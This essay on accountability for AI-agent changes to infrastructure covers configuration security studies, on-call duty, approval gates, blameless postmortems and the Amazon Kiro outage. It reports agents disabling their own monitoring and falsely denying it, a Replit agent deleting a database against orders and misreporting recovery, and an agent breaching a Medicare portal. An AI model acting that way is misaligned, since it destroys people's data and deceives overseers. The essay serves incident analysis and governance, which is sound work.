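Each setting needs a date and a named person, because a team can't answer questions in a meeting. A manager who refuses the time to build or test a control is accountable for its absence.

### How secure agent-written infrastructure configuration is

These controls matter partly because agents don't reliably write secure configuration. Most studies check security with scanners, which compare configuration files with lists of security rules. In one benchmark, *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), 42.7% of the syntactically correct files that were generated failed to deploy. Only 9.0% of those that deployed met the security rules.

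*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested how much instructions matter by asking seven models to write files for Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud resources, in 17 scenarios. When the prompt didn't mention security, four of the files that Claude Opus 4 wrote passed the Trivy security scanner. General advice, such as to encrypt data and block public access, raised the number to 105, and a detailed list of the scanner's own rules raised it to 124 out of 134. More detail did not always help. GPT-5.4 rose from two passes to 51 with general advice, but fell to 24 out of 146 with the detailed list.

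These passes depend heavily on the scanner. Under a stricter one, Checkov, Claude passed on only 31 of the same 134 files. But two of the most common Checkov failures were missing event notifications and missing copies in another region, neither of which would expose a customer's files. The result for general advice is more useful, because an engineer who types only "get uploads working" is using the kind of prompt that did worst.

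Human engineers write insecure configuration too. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a study that found overly generous administrator permissions in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it surveyed. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) scanned 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner findings per resource as the human-written ones. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, in files that set up a single resource, and shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.4 times in files with 20 or more. Shaw notes that a five-line definition of a storage bucket looks obviously correct, so engineers may give the riskiest files the least attention.

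This comparison has serious weaknesses. By Shaw's own count, 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port, so many of the findings reflect what the model was told to do. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human files. But the human files were not written for the same tasks, and some were minimal teaching examples. The scanners also flag rule violations, which attackers may not be able to exploit. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies and may do better.

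Real pull requests show a smaller difference, if any. Barrak and colleagues used language models to label the changes and people to correct for labelling errors. They estimated that 14.2% of pull requests with undisclosed agent work broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human ones, but could not establish that the difference was real. In real projects, an engineer often corrects an agent's work before anyone else sees it, which may explain why the gap is less clear than in Shaw's benchmark.

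The kind of change may matter more than who wrote it. Of the agents' pull requests that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions. About a quarter of those that moved or removed infrastructure might have destroyed a database or other stored data, although the researchers treat that figure as tentative. A company can use these rates to decide which kinds of change to check most carefully. The delegating engineer should answer for instructions that leave out security, and the platform team should answer for running a scanner on every change before deployment.

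### Whom to page for a change nobody wrote

Someone has to deal with whatever gets past the scanner. In 2006 Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, summed up one widely adopted norm as "You build it, you run it". Developers who are woken at night by their own faults have a reason to prevent the next one. In the 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives the same reason for keeping on-call teams small. A few people who are often on call will spend their other days fixing the causes of the alarms, but a hundred people who each take one shift a year will not.

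When an agent makes a change, there may be no engineer who built it in the usual sense. This problem is older than AI agents. As paddo recounts, in October 2025 two copies of an Amazon program for managing internet addresses got out of step, and one deleted a record that the other had just put live, which took down a major database service for nearly three hours. No engineer had written that deletion, but a team was running the program and could be expected to explain what happened.

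The same reasoning suggests that when an engineer delegates a change to an agent, the engineer's team should run it in production. The first page should go to the on-call engineer of the team that owns the service, and the alert should list recent changes and the accountable owner of each. In the storage-bucket leak, a list of recent changes to the bucket, with the delegating engineer's name and number, might have cut an hour of tracing to a few minutes. A change's owner can't stay available forever, so after a few weeks the whole team should take over and name a new contact.

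Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more knowledge or authority. For example, Palcuie used to work on a Google team that other reliability engineers called when they couldn't handle an outage. When an agent's change causes a problem, the on-call engineer needs to be able to reach both the owner, who knows what the task was, and someone on the platform team who can remove the agent's access. Calling them early should never count against the engineer.

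An agent can keep working after the shift that started it ends, so handover matters too. Palcuie's team in London hands over to the US West Coast at 6 p.m., and Claude condenses the shift's several hundred messages into a paragraph with links. He calls this perhaps the most straightforward benefit of using Claude, though it depends on engineers recording their work as they go. A handover should also list every agent still running, what it can change and who owns it. If the incoming engineer won't take responsibility for an agent, the outgoing engineer should stop it.

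An on-call engineer also needs the authority to halt any agent in production without first asking its owner or a manager. Stopping an agent wrongly usually causes some delay, but an agent left running while the engineer waits for permission might destroy a database. If a company withholds that authority, its on-call engineers fail the control test for anything the agent does while they wait, and whoever withheld the authority should answer for it instead.

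Refusing to support a service at all is harder to justify. An engineer shouldn't abandon a service during an outage, when customers need it back, but a team can decline to take one on. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's book about its own practice, describes how a reliability team can hand on-call duty back to a service's developers until the service meets the team's standards. The same option makes sense for software that agents wrote and nobody understands.

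Before accepting a service, an on-call team can reasonably ask for a person who can explain what it does and how it is likely to fail, a tested way to return it to a safe state, and a working stop control. Asking for someone who can explain every line is too much, since nobody can do that for most large systems. Palcuie learned Anthropic's systems by being on call alone for three months. If the team refuses a service because those basics are missing, the people who wanted it released should be on call for it. A manager who overrules the refusal takes on responsibility for the result. The IEEE Computer Society's code implies this by forbidding managers to punish engineers for raising such concerns.

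### What agents get right and wrong during an incident

On-call engineers increasingly use agents to help them. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer hears at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests have stopped running and asks Claude to investigate. Claude traces the problem to a setting somebody had switched on that morning. Palcuie now asks Claude before he checks his monitoring dashboards, but he doesn't think Claude can replace the person on call.

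Claude is best at gathering evidence, a task at which Palcuie calls it superhuman. On New Year's Eve, errors rose on the servers that run Claude. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and within seconds it found a fault in the image-handling code. It then found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that Palcuie should therefore stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have filed an ordinary bug report and never called the team that deals with account abuse.

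Claude is much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache partly processed prompts to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When the cache fails, the servers have to redo that work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude concludes that more customers have arrived and the company needs more servers, when the solution is to repair the cache. Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. He says that adding a note to Claude's instructions fixes this case, but that Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others.

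Palcuie worries that a new colleague would immediately believe the wrong diagnosis. That would be a commission error like those pilots and students made in the experiments on automation bias, and an engineer woken at night would find it hard to resist. Before acting on a diagnosis, the engineer could ask what else would produce the same graph. A reversible action can also test the diagnosis. Palcuie suggests that if Claude suspects a recent release and rolling it back is easy, the engineer could do so and see whether the errors stop.

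Somarouthu's account is more favourable. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the query behind each claim, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. In another incident, the evidence suggested a general shortage of capacity, the explanation that Claude wrongly favours in Palcuie's example. The agent matched each error to the part of the system it came from and found that 96.5% of them came from two isolated groups of servers.

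Both accounts come from companies that sell the tools, and a few cases can't show how often the diagnoses are wrong. The accounts agree that a person should make the decision. The engineer who does so is accountable for it, and can first check the diagnosis using the links to evidence.

Good agents also leave engineers with less practice at handling incidents. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that routine incidents are how engineers safely learn the way their systems fail. Once agents handle those, engineers are left with the hardest incidents and less experience. Palcuie shares this worry and has no solution. A company could hold regular drills, or have engineers handle some routine incidents without agents. If it does neither, managers should expect that someone may handle a rare emergency badly, and they should answer for much of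 the result.

### When the harm ends before anyone answers the page

An on-call engineer, however skilled, may arrive too late to prevent any damage. Suppose the storage-bucket company gives an ops agent write access and asks it to remove unused resources overnight. The agent mistakes the database that records who owns each file for an old copy. The times below are invented, except for the last step, which is based on Palcuie's remark that he takes five to ten minutes to reach his computer after a page.

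| Minutes and seconds since the agent started | Event | What the on-call engineer can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent begins its task | Nothing |
| 0:30 | It finishes deleting the database | Nothing |
| 1:30 | Monitoring detects failures and pages the engineer | Nothing yet |
| 6:30 | The engineer acknowledges the page, five minutes after it went out | Further damage, if a phone can stop the agent |
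| 11:30 | The engineer reaches a computer | The recovery |

The deletion took 30 seconds, and the engineer reached a computer 11 minutes after it. The page itself arrived a minute after the deletion, so even an immediate response could not have prevented the harm, and the engineer could control only the recovery.

Earlier decisions also limited how much data could be recovered. If the agent started deleting records at 2 a.m. and the last backup ran at midnight, the company loses two hours of records. With a backup every five minutes, it would lose at most five minutes' worth. Neither figure depends on the on-call engineer, so the people who set the backup schedule and granted the write access have to explain the loss. The engineer answers for how they respond to the deletion. If they restored the database before cutting off the agent, they would risk a second deletion.

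Slower harm gives the engineer more control. If the agent instead sent incorrect invoices to 60,000 customers at ten a second, it would take 100 minutes to finish. An engineer who acknowledged the page after six and a half minutes and immediately stopped the agent from a phone would limit the damage to 3,900 invoices, while one who waited to reach a computer would let 6,900 go out. An engineer who had a working stop control but ignored the page until morning would have a lot to answer for, unlike the one who lost a database in 30 seconds.

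### Which actions should wait for a person

An approval step would have saved the database by making the agent wait before deleting it. Engineers object, with good reason, that approvals slow down repairs and that people end up clicking through them, as they do with constant requests for code review. NIST's post compares this habit to a known attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. An engineer could then take the blame for an action they approved by reflex.

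Agents should need approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In an investigation with 200 tool calls, asking about every call would produce 200 prompts. If 96.9% of the calls only read information, as in Somarouthu's team, asking about the rest would produce about six, and perhaps one of those would be for an irreversible action. An engineer who gets a single request in a night has time to read it and more reason to think it matters.

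*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a method that sends an approval request to a person's phone and lets the agent carry on with other steps while it waits. The request can explain what the agent wants to do, and the system records the answer. If a full disk has caused an outage, the agent could add temporary storage immediately and ask about deleting old files later. A request to delete the ownership database should include the time of the latest backup, so the engineer knows what they might lose.

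A company has to judge whether a command's consequences can be reversed, as well as the command itself. Making a public bucket private again doesn't undo a leak. Exposing data, sending messages and moving money therefore belong on the list alongside deletion. The person who writes the list answers for what it leaves out.

This also means loosening and tightening access can have different rules. An ops agent might need approval to make a bucket public but not to close one. Closing the wrong bucket could break images on the company's website, but only until somebody reopened it. In the storage-bucket leak, an agent allowed to close the bucket when the alarm sounded would have saved the hour the on-call engineer spent looking for it.

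## Writing the postmortem and deciding on consequences

Once the on-call engineer has closed the storage bucket, the company has to find out why it was public and decide whether anyone should face consequences. It should keep these two jobs separate. Engineers who expect their explanations to be used as evidence in a disciplinary case have a reason to leave things out, so many software companies make their postmortems blameless.

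### Why postmortems are blameless

John Allspaw of Etsy, an online marketplace, helped to spread this practice among software companies. In a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013), he writes that when a company punishes mistakes instead, engineers stop giving details, managers lose track of how people actually do the work, and the weakness that caused the failure stays in place for the next engineer to run into.

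A blameless postmortem lets engineers safely explain what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw reasons that an engineer's action must have made sense to them at the time, or they wouldn't have taken it, so the review should find out why. He contrasts a "first story", in which human error causes the failure, with a "second story", in which the error results from weaknesses deeper in the organisation. In the first story of the storage-bucket leak, the reviewer skimmed a settings file. In the second, the dangerous lines sat inside a larger change, the tests had passed, the manager had allowed no extra time for review and the deployment system accepted public buckets.

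Etsy (2016) published an example based on notes from a real meeting. An engineer called Phil apologised for a nine-minute outage and said he hadn't been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to write "engineer error", but the facilitator asked Phil to go back over the release. Two colleagues had reviewed his change, and he had waited for the automated tests and read the results as showing no failures. When he put the results page on the big screen, a colleague read the number of failures as eight. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, and most people in the room had misread it too. If the facilitator had accepted Phil's apology, people would have kept misreading the page.

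Google's reliability engineers follow similar rules, set out in *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book. When they write a postmortem, they assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is a sensible basis for an interview, though it may turn out to be false. Google also advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any data loss or any release that the on-call engineer has to roll back. A team that uses agents could add any case in which an agent exceeded its task, even if nobody was harmed.

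The evidence that this approach makes systems safer is weaker than its popularity suggests. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures. Aviation has better data. James Reason's chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) describes a British Airways reporting scheme in which the airline told crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported. Reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Other changes at the airline may explain some of that fall. Reason also cites a Swedish study in which a reporting scheme brought more suggestions from workers but no significant drop in accidents. Protecting people who report mistakes seems to produce more information, which helps only if the organisation acts on it.

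### How a blameless review holds people to account

People still have to explain themselves in a blameless postmortem, which meets the first part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Allspaw says engineers who made a mistake should also help design the fixes and teach others how to avoid it. He writes on Kitchen Soap that they are "very much on the hook" for making the company safer.

Each repair must also have an owner. Google has senior engineers review a draft postmortem to check, among other things, whether it examines causes deeply enough and whether its action plan is appropriate. If the storage-bucket team's only action was to remind reviewers to be careful, the draft should fail that review. "The platform team will block public buckets by Friday" is a better action because it names a responsible team, a deadline and a change the company can verify.

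Stay SaaSy's blog post *Blameful Post-Mortems* objects that blameless reviews let people avoid hearing that a failure was their fault and that they must change. Some teams probably do use the word "blameless" to avoid an awkward conversation. But the reviewer's team lead can tell the reviewer privately that settings files need a full reading, without judging the reviewer in the postmortem. Engineers also need this kind of feedback after a careless approval that did no harm, when there would be no postmortem.

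Reason calls a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a few people act recklessly or maliciously, and colleagues lose faith in a company that lets them get away with it. He estimates from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

### Just culture and the substitution test

A just culture separates honest error from risky habits and recklessness, and responds differently to each. European aviation's *Just Culture Manifesto* protects front-line staff whose decisions match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Reason turned the distinction into a decision tree. Investigators apply it separately to each unsafe act, asking roughly these questions in order:

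1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had they taken drugs or alcohol, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did they knowingly break a safe procedure? If the procedure was missing, wrong or unworkable, the system induced the violation. If it was sound, the person may have been reckless.
4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, poor training or inexperience may explain it, and failing that, the person may have been negligent.
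5. Do they have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or a different job, even if this error was blameless.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. In the storage-bucket case, investigators would imagine another reviewer with the same knowledge, workload and passing tests, and ask whether that person would also have skimmed the settings. Reason suggests asking the reviewer's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same.

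After a leak, peers may overestimate how careful they would have been, so a company should look for better evidence than their opinions. If it has been planting defects such as public access rules in reviews, it already knows how often reviewers catch them. If they catch three in ten, this reviewer did what most reviewers do. To judge the delegating engineer, the company could give the original bug report to several engineers who haven't heard about the leak and see how many tell the agent to keep the files private.

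The substitution test compares people with what their colleagues do, not with what they should do. If everyone on the team skims settings files, a reviewer who skims one passes. That is a fair reason not to punish the reviewer, but investigators should then ask who let skimming become normal. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the international aviation network GAIN, pairs the test with Reason's foresight test. People fail the foresight test if they knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. An engineer who chose to leave ten agents changing access rules overnight, and planned to approve the results unread, would probably fail.

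David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who popularised just culture in American hospitals, describes three categories of behaviour in an interview with PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, 2007). A reviewer who is interrupted halfway through a settings file and honestly believes they finished it has made a human error, and the company should look for ways to make that error less likely. One who skims because such files are usually fine shows at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. One who sees that customers' documents will become public and approves anyway is reckless, and Marx accepts punishment for that. The reviewer in the original example showed at-risk behaviour.

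Marx judges people on the risk they chose to take, not on the harm that followed. By that standard, if the company disciplines this reviewer, it should also discipline everyone who approved a settings file that month without reading it, including those whose changes turned out to be harmless. Disciplining only this reviewer would be punishing them for bad luck. Marx also warns that people drift away from rules that nobody enforces. A hospital can call a skipped safety check reckless only if it consistently treats it that way, and a software company that has ignored skimming for a year has not met that condition.

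The schemes differ on carelessness. GAIN, following Marx, would not punish someone who should have recognised a risk but didn't. Reason puts possible negligence in a grey area that needs judgement. GAIN's rule is the better default for delegated work because teams are still learning which mistakes agents make, but it is harder to defend once a team has had a clear warning.

### Who draws the line

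Somebody still has to decide which category fits, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks that decision matters more than the categories themselves. Dekker (2009) argues in *Just culture* that blame depends on how people describe an act, and that different accounts of the same incident lead to different remedies. In a later interview, PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he cites Terry von Thaden's research in US hospitals, where doctors typically found the results of just-culture procedures fair and nurses typically found them unfair.

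Dekker recommends that people from several levels of the hierarchy help make the decision, including some who do the work every day. In the storage-bucket case, the panel should include an engineer who regularly reviews agents' changes, but not the manager who set the delivery targets, because the manager's own conduct is in question. The facilitator of the postmortem should also stay off the panel. Reason found that successful aviation schemes separate the people who collect reports from those who can impose sanctions, and he quotes a warning that disciplining one person over their own report could stop others from reporting. A panel should therefore rely on logs and other independent records wherever it can.

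Dekker would punish people only as a last resort, after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system. Robert Wachter, who interviewed him for PSNet, worried that staff could then excuse anything by pointing to some imperfection, such as the colour of the soap. Wachter has a point, since no company ever finishes fixing its systems. It makes sense to look for system causes first, as Dekker advises, but an engineer who lied about reading a change shouldn't escape consequences because the review queue was also too long.

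### What to keep when an agent took the action

An agent can't reliably answer the questions Allspaw would ask an engineer. When someone asks why it opened the bucket, it generates new text that may sound like a memory but need not match what produced the command. It can also get plain facts wrong. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

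A widely reported case from July 2025 had the same problem. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, and had told it to make no further changes. It deleted his live database anyway. The agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he later restored it. Anyone who had believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, a remedy that doesn't depend on what an agent says or does.

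An agent's explanation is at best a lead to check against the records, which the company should save before anyone resumes the session or the vendor deletes it. People misremember things too, as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study did, but coworkers can question an engineer about a decision the engineer actually made.

| Record | What it could settle about the storage bucket |
|---|---|
| The original instruction and every later message | Whether anyone told the agent to keep the files private |
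| Standing instructions and documents the agent read | Whether a company guide pointed it towards public access |
| Each command and its result, in order | Whether it tried a narrower permission first |
| Model version, tool version and settings | Whether the behaviour began after a vendor's update |
| Permissions in force, and who granted them | Whether the agent could have acted without the pull request |
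| Warnings and approval requests shown to people | What the engineer and the reviewer could have known |

These logs may contain customers' data, so the company should restrict access to them and keep that data out of the postmortem, as Google does.

With good records, the team can also run an experiment that is impossible with a person. They can build an isolated copy of the system, give the same model the same instruction 20 times and count how often it makes the bucket public. If it does so six times, the leak was not a rare accident. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a fault with that rate has a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 runs (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The team can then add "files must stay private" to the instruction and repeat the test. If the model stops making the bucket public, the missing sentence probably mattered. The experiment works only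 if the vendor still offers the same model and the copy resembles the original system closely enough.

Teams increasingly ask AI to diagnose the failure as well. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders, 93% of whom said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's cause. The survey came from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, a person should trace each claim in an AI-drafted postmortem to a log entry before the team accepts it.

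### The Cost Explorer outage

A postmortem that concludes "the AI did it" or "user error" stops too early. Blaming the AI leads a company to change the model but leave its permissions alone. Blaming the user identifies a person's mistake but doesn't explain why it could do so much damage. A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a useful example because two public accounts of it support different conclusions.

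The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

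Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 geographic regions. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the event. It afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

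Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions.

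These accounts could both be true, since a misconfigured role could have given Kiro the access, and Kiro could have used it to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The two sides also disagreed about a second event. Amazon called the claim that this event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

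The table writes up the December outage in two ways, assuming that the Financial Times was right about the deletion.

| | Written as user error | Written as a systems finding |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | An engineer ran Kiro with a misconfigured role, which interrupted Cost Explorer | An agent inherited an engineer's overly broad role and could delete a live environment without a second person's approval |
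| Next question | Why didn't the engineer check the role? | Who else has a role like this, and why did recovery take 13 hours? |
| Remedies | Correct the role, retrain the engineer, remind everyone to check their permissions | Audit every role, give agents narrower access than engineers, require approval for deletions, practise rebuilding the environment |
| Remaining weakness | The next engineer with a broad role can cause the same outage | People may approve requests by habit, and urgent repairs may take longer |

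Amazon's label belongs in the first column, but mandatory peer review belongs in the second because it reflects a finding about the system: the company evidently decided that one person's mistake shouldn't be enough to cause such an outage. Its argument that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand, is also a reason to fix everyone's access instead of correcting one engineer.

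"Coincidence" is harder to accept. The role determined what Kiro could do, but if the Financial Times was right, Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair. An investigator would need the session log to judge that, and to see whether Kiro had proposed the deletion to anyone first.

Even "user" is ambiguous, because Amazon's statement doesn't identify who configured the role. It may not have been the engineer who started Kiro, and if it wasn't, the label turns that engineer into a moral crumple zone. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro. The goal doesn't prove that anyone was rushing, but a systems finding would cover it, because people who push a tool's adoption are responsible for making sure the safeguards keep up.

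### Bad advice from an old wiki page

Three months later Amazon faced a similar dispute about its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that four serious incidents hit the site in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

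Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", but added that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

This explanation goes further than the one for Cost Explorer because it includes a weakness in the system. It still leaves open why nobody had updated the wiki page, why the tool gave no effective warning about the page's age, and why the engineer trusted the answer. Calling the cause unrelated to AI leaves out the tool's part, but AI wasn't the only cause, since the old page could have misled a person reading it directly. The useful repairs are to give such pages owners and expiry dates, make the tool show the date of its source, and limit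 how much of the site one mistaken change can affect.

The reference might have been deleted because it was wrong, or only because it was embarrassing. Teams should keep earlier drafts of a postmortem so that anyone who asks why a suspected cause was removed can find the evidence against it.

The two sides also disagreed about what changed afterwards. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both could be true if the friction applied to every change in those areas, whether or not the engineer had used AI. A company can't fairly discipline engineers for breaking a rule it denies having,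 so they need to know whether AI-assisted changes have their own approval requirements.

### An engineer's own account

Engineers who describe their own failures often blame themselves, as Phil did at Etsy. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live version, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks.

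His account is useful because he says which safeguards were missing. He told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. In a company, different people might have set up the laptop, granted the agent's access and protected the database. If an engineer there says "I over-relied on the agent", the facilitator should thank them for their candour and ask why a new laptop could change what was safe to delete.

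### Telling people outside the company

A thorough postmortem takes weeks, and people whose data has leaked can't wait that long. *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (Dekker, 2024) starts with who is hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs. It lists information first among the direct victims' needs. Customers in the storage-bucket case would want to know which documents strangers had copied and when, so they could protect themselves.

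A company can publish its incidents without the people affected hearing in time, as OpenAI's record shows. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing them helps other companies that run agents. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, officials could not check the damage for themselves or warn anyone.

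Before any failure occurs, the storage-bucket company should give someone the authority and the duty to notify customers and regulators. That person should report the confirmed facts within days and correct them as the investigation continues. Neither the delegating engineer nor their manager should decide whether to disclose the leak, since both have an interest in keeping it secret.

### Consequences for the six parties

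What each party deserves depends largely on what they knew. The table covers three variants of the storage-bucket leak. In the first, nobody had any specific warning. In the second, an agent had made a test bucket public a month earlier, and everyone had received a notice about it with an instruction to read settings files in full. In the third, the party knew that this particular bucket was public or about to become public, and that it held customers' documents.

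| Party | No specific warning | Knew the general risk | Knew about this bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating engineer | Explains the instruction and helps write a better template for tasks | Coaching, and a second person approves their plans for access changes for three months | Disciplinary hearing, with dismissal possible if they hid it |
| Reviewer | Explains the approval and helps redesign the review | Coaching, and no approvals of access rules until trained | Disciplinary hearing, with dismissal possible |
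| On-call engineer | None, and thanks for closing the bucket | None, but practice at tracing this kind of alarm | Hearing if they could have closed it and chose to wait |
| Platform team | Blocks public buckets by a fixed date | Its head explains the delay to senior managers, with a formal warning if they had the time and ignored the risk | Hearing for whoever saw the danger and left the bucket open |
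| Manager | Sets aside time for review and lowers targets to match | Formal warning if they knew reviewers were skimming and still raised targets | Hearing, with removal from management possible |
| Tool vendor | Receives a full report and a request for safer defaults | Must explain why it gave no warning, or risks losing the contract | Faces termination of the contract and a claim for any recoverable losses |

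The original story is closest to the first variant, although the engineer and the reviewer were careless even without a warning. Both should have to explain themselves, and the team lead should tell them plainly what to do differently. Neither should lose pay or a promotion over this one failure, because the company had given them no clear rule and other people had left out the safeguards.

In the second variant, the delegating engineer and the reviewer were taking a known shortcut, so they should get coaching and temporary limits on their work, and face discipline only if they keep taking it. The panel should also check whether they could have followed the notice. If the notice required reviewers to read every settings file but the manager gave them ten minutes for a half-hour review, the rule was unworkable in Reason's sense, and most of the consequences should fall on the manager.

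The third variant is different because somebody knowingly put customers at risk. The panel still has to confirm what the person knew, from messages or from warnings they acknowledged. An automatic alert proves little if it arrived among several hundred false alarms that week. If the evidence confirms that the person knew of the danger, the consequences should be the same whether or not strangers found the files.

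For the same conduct, the manager and the head of the platform team should face consequences at least as serious as the engineers', since they had more power to prevent the leak. GAIN's guide includes a chart by the psychologist Patrick Hudson that assigns duties to managers and supervisors as well as workers. When everyone routinely breaks a rule, the chart calls for coaching at every level for condoning it. Coaching only the reviewer would leave the skimming in place.

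A customer can't discipline a vendor, and the contract may rule out compensation. The customer can still withhold new business, require different defaults or publish what it found. The vendor would rarely know about one customer's bucket, so the third column applies only if the vendor's staff had seen the problem, for example while handling a support request.

Consequences can also be positive. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He limited the damage by rolling the release back at once, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting. The storage-bucket company could reward the on-call engineer, or anyone who admits to having approved another public bucket. Reason argues that rewards change behaviour best when they come soon after it, and that delayed punishment tends to breed resentment. The company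 should therefore thank people within days and not leave anyone waiting months for a decision.

The engineers will also need support. Dekker calls practitioners involved in an incident "second victims", and Dekker's checklist includes helping them return to their jobs. If the company dismissed the delegating engineer for an honest mistake, it would lose the person who now knows best how a one-line instruction can expose a bucket of customers' files.
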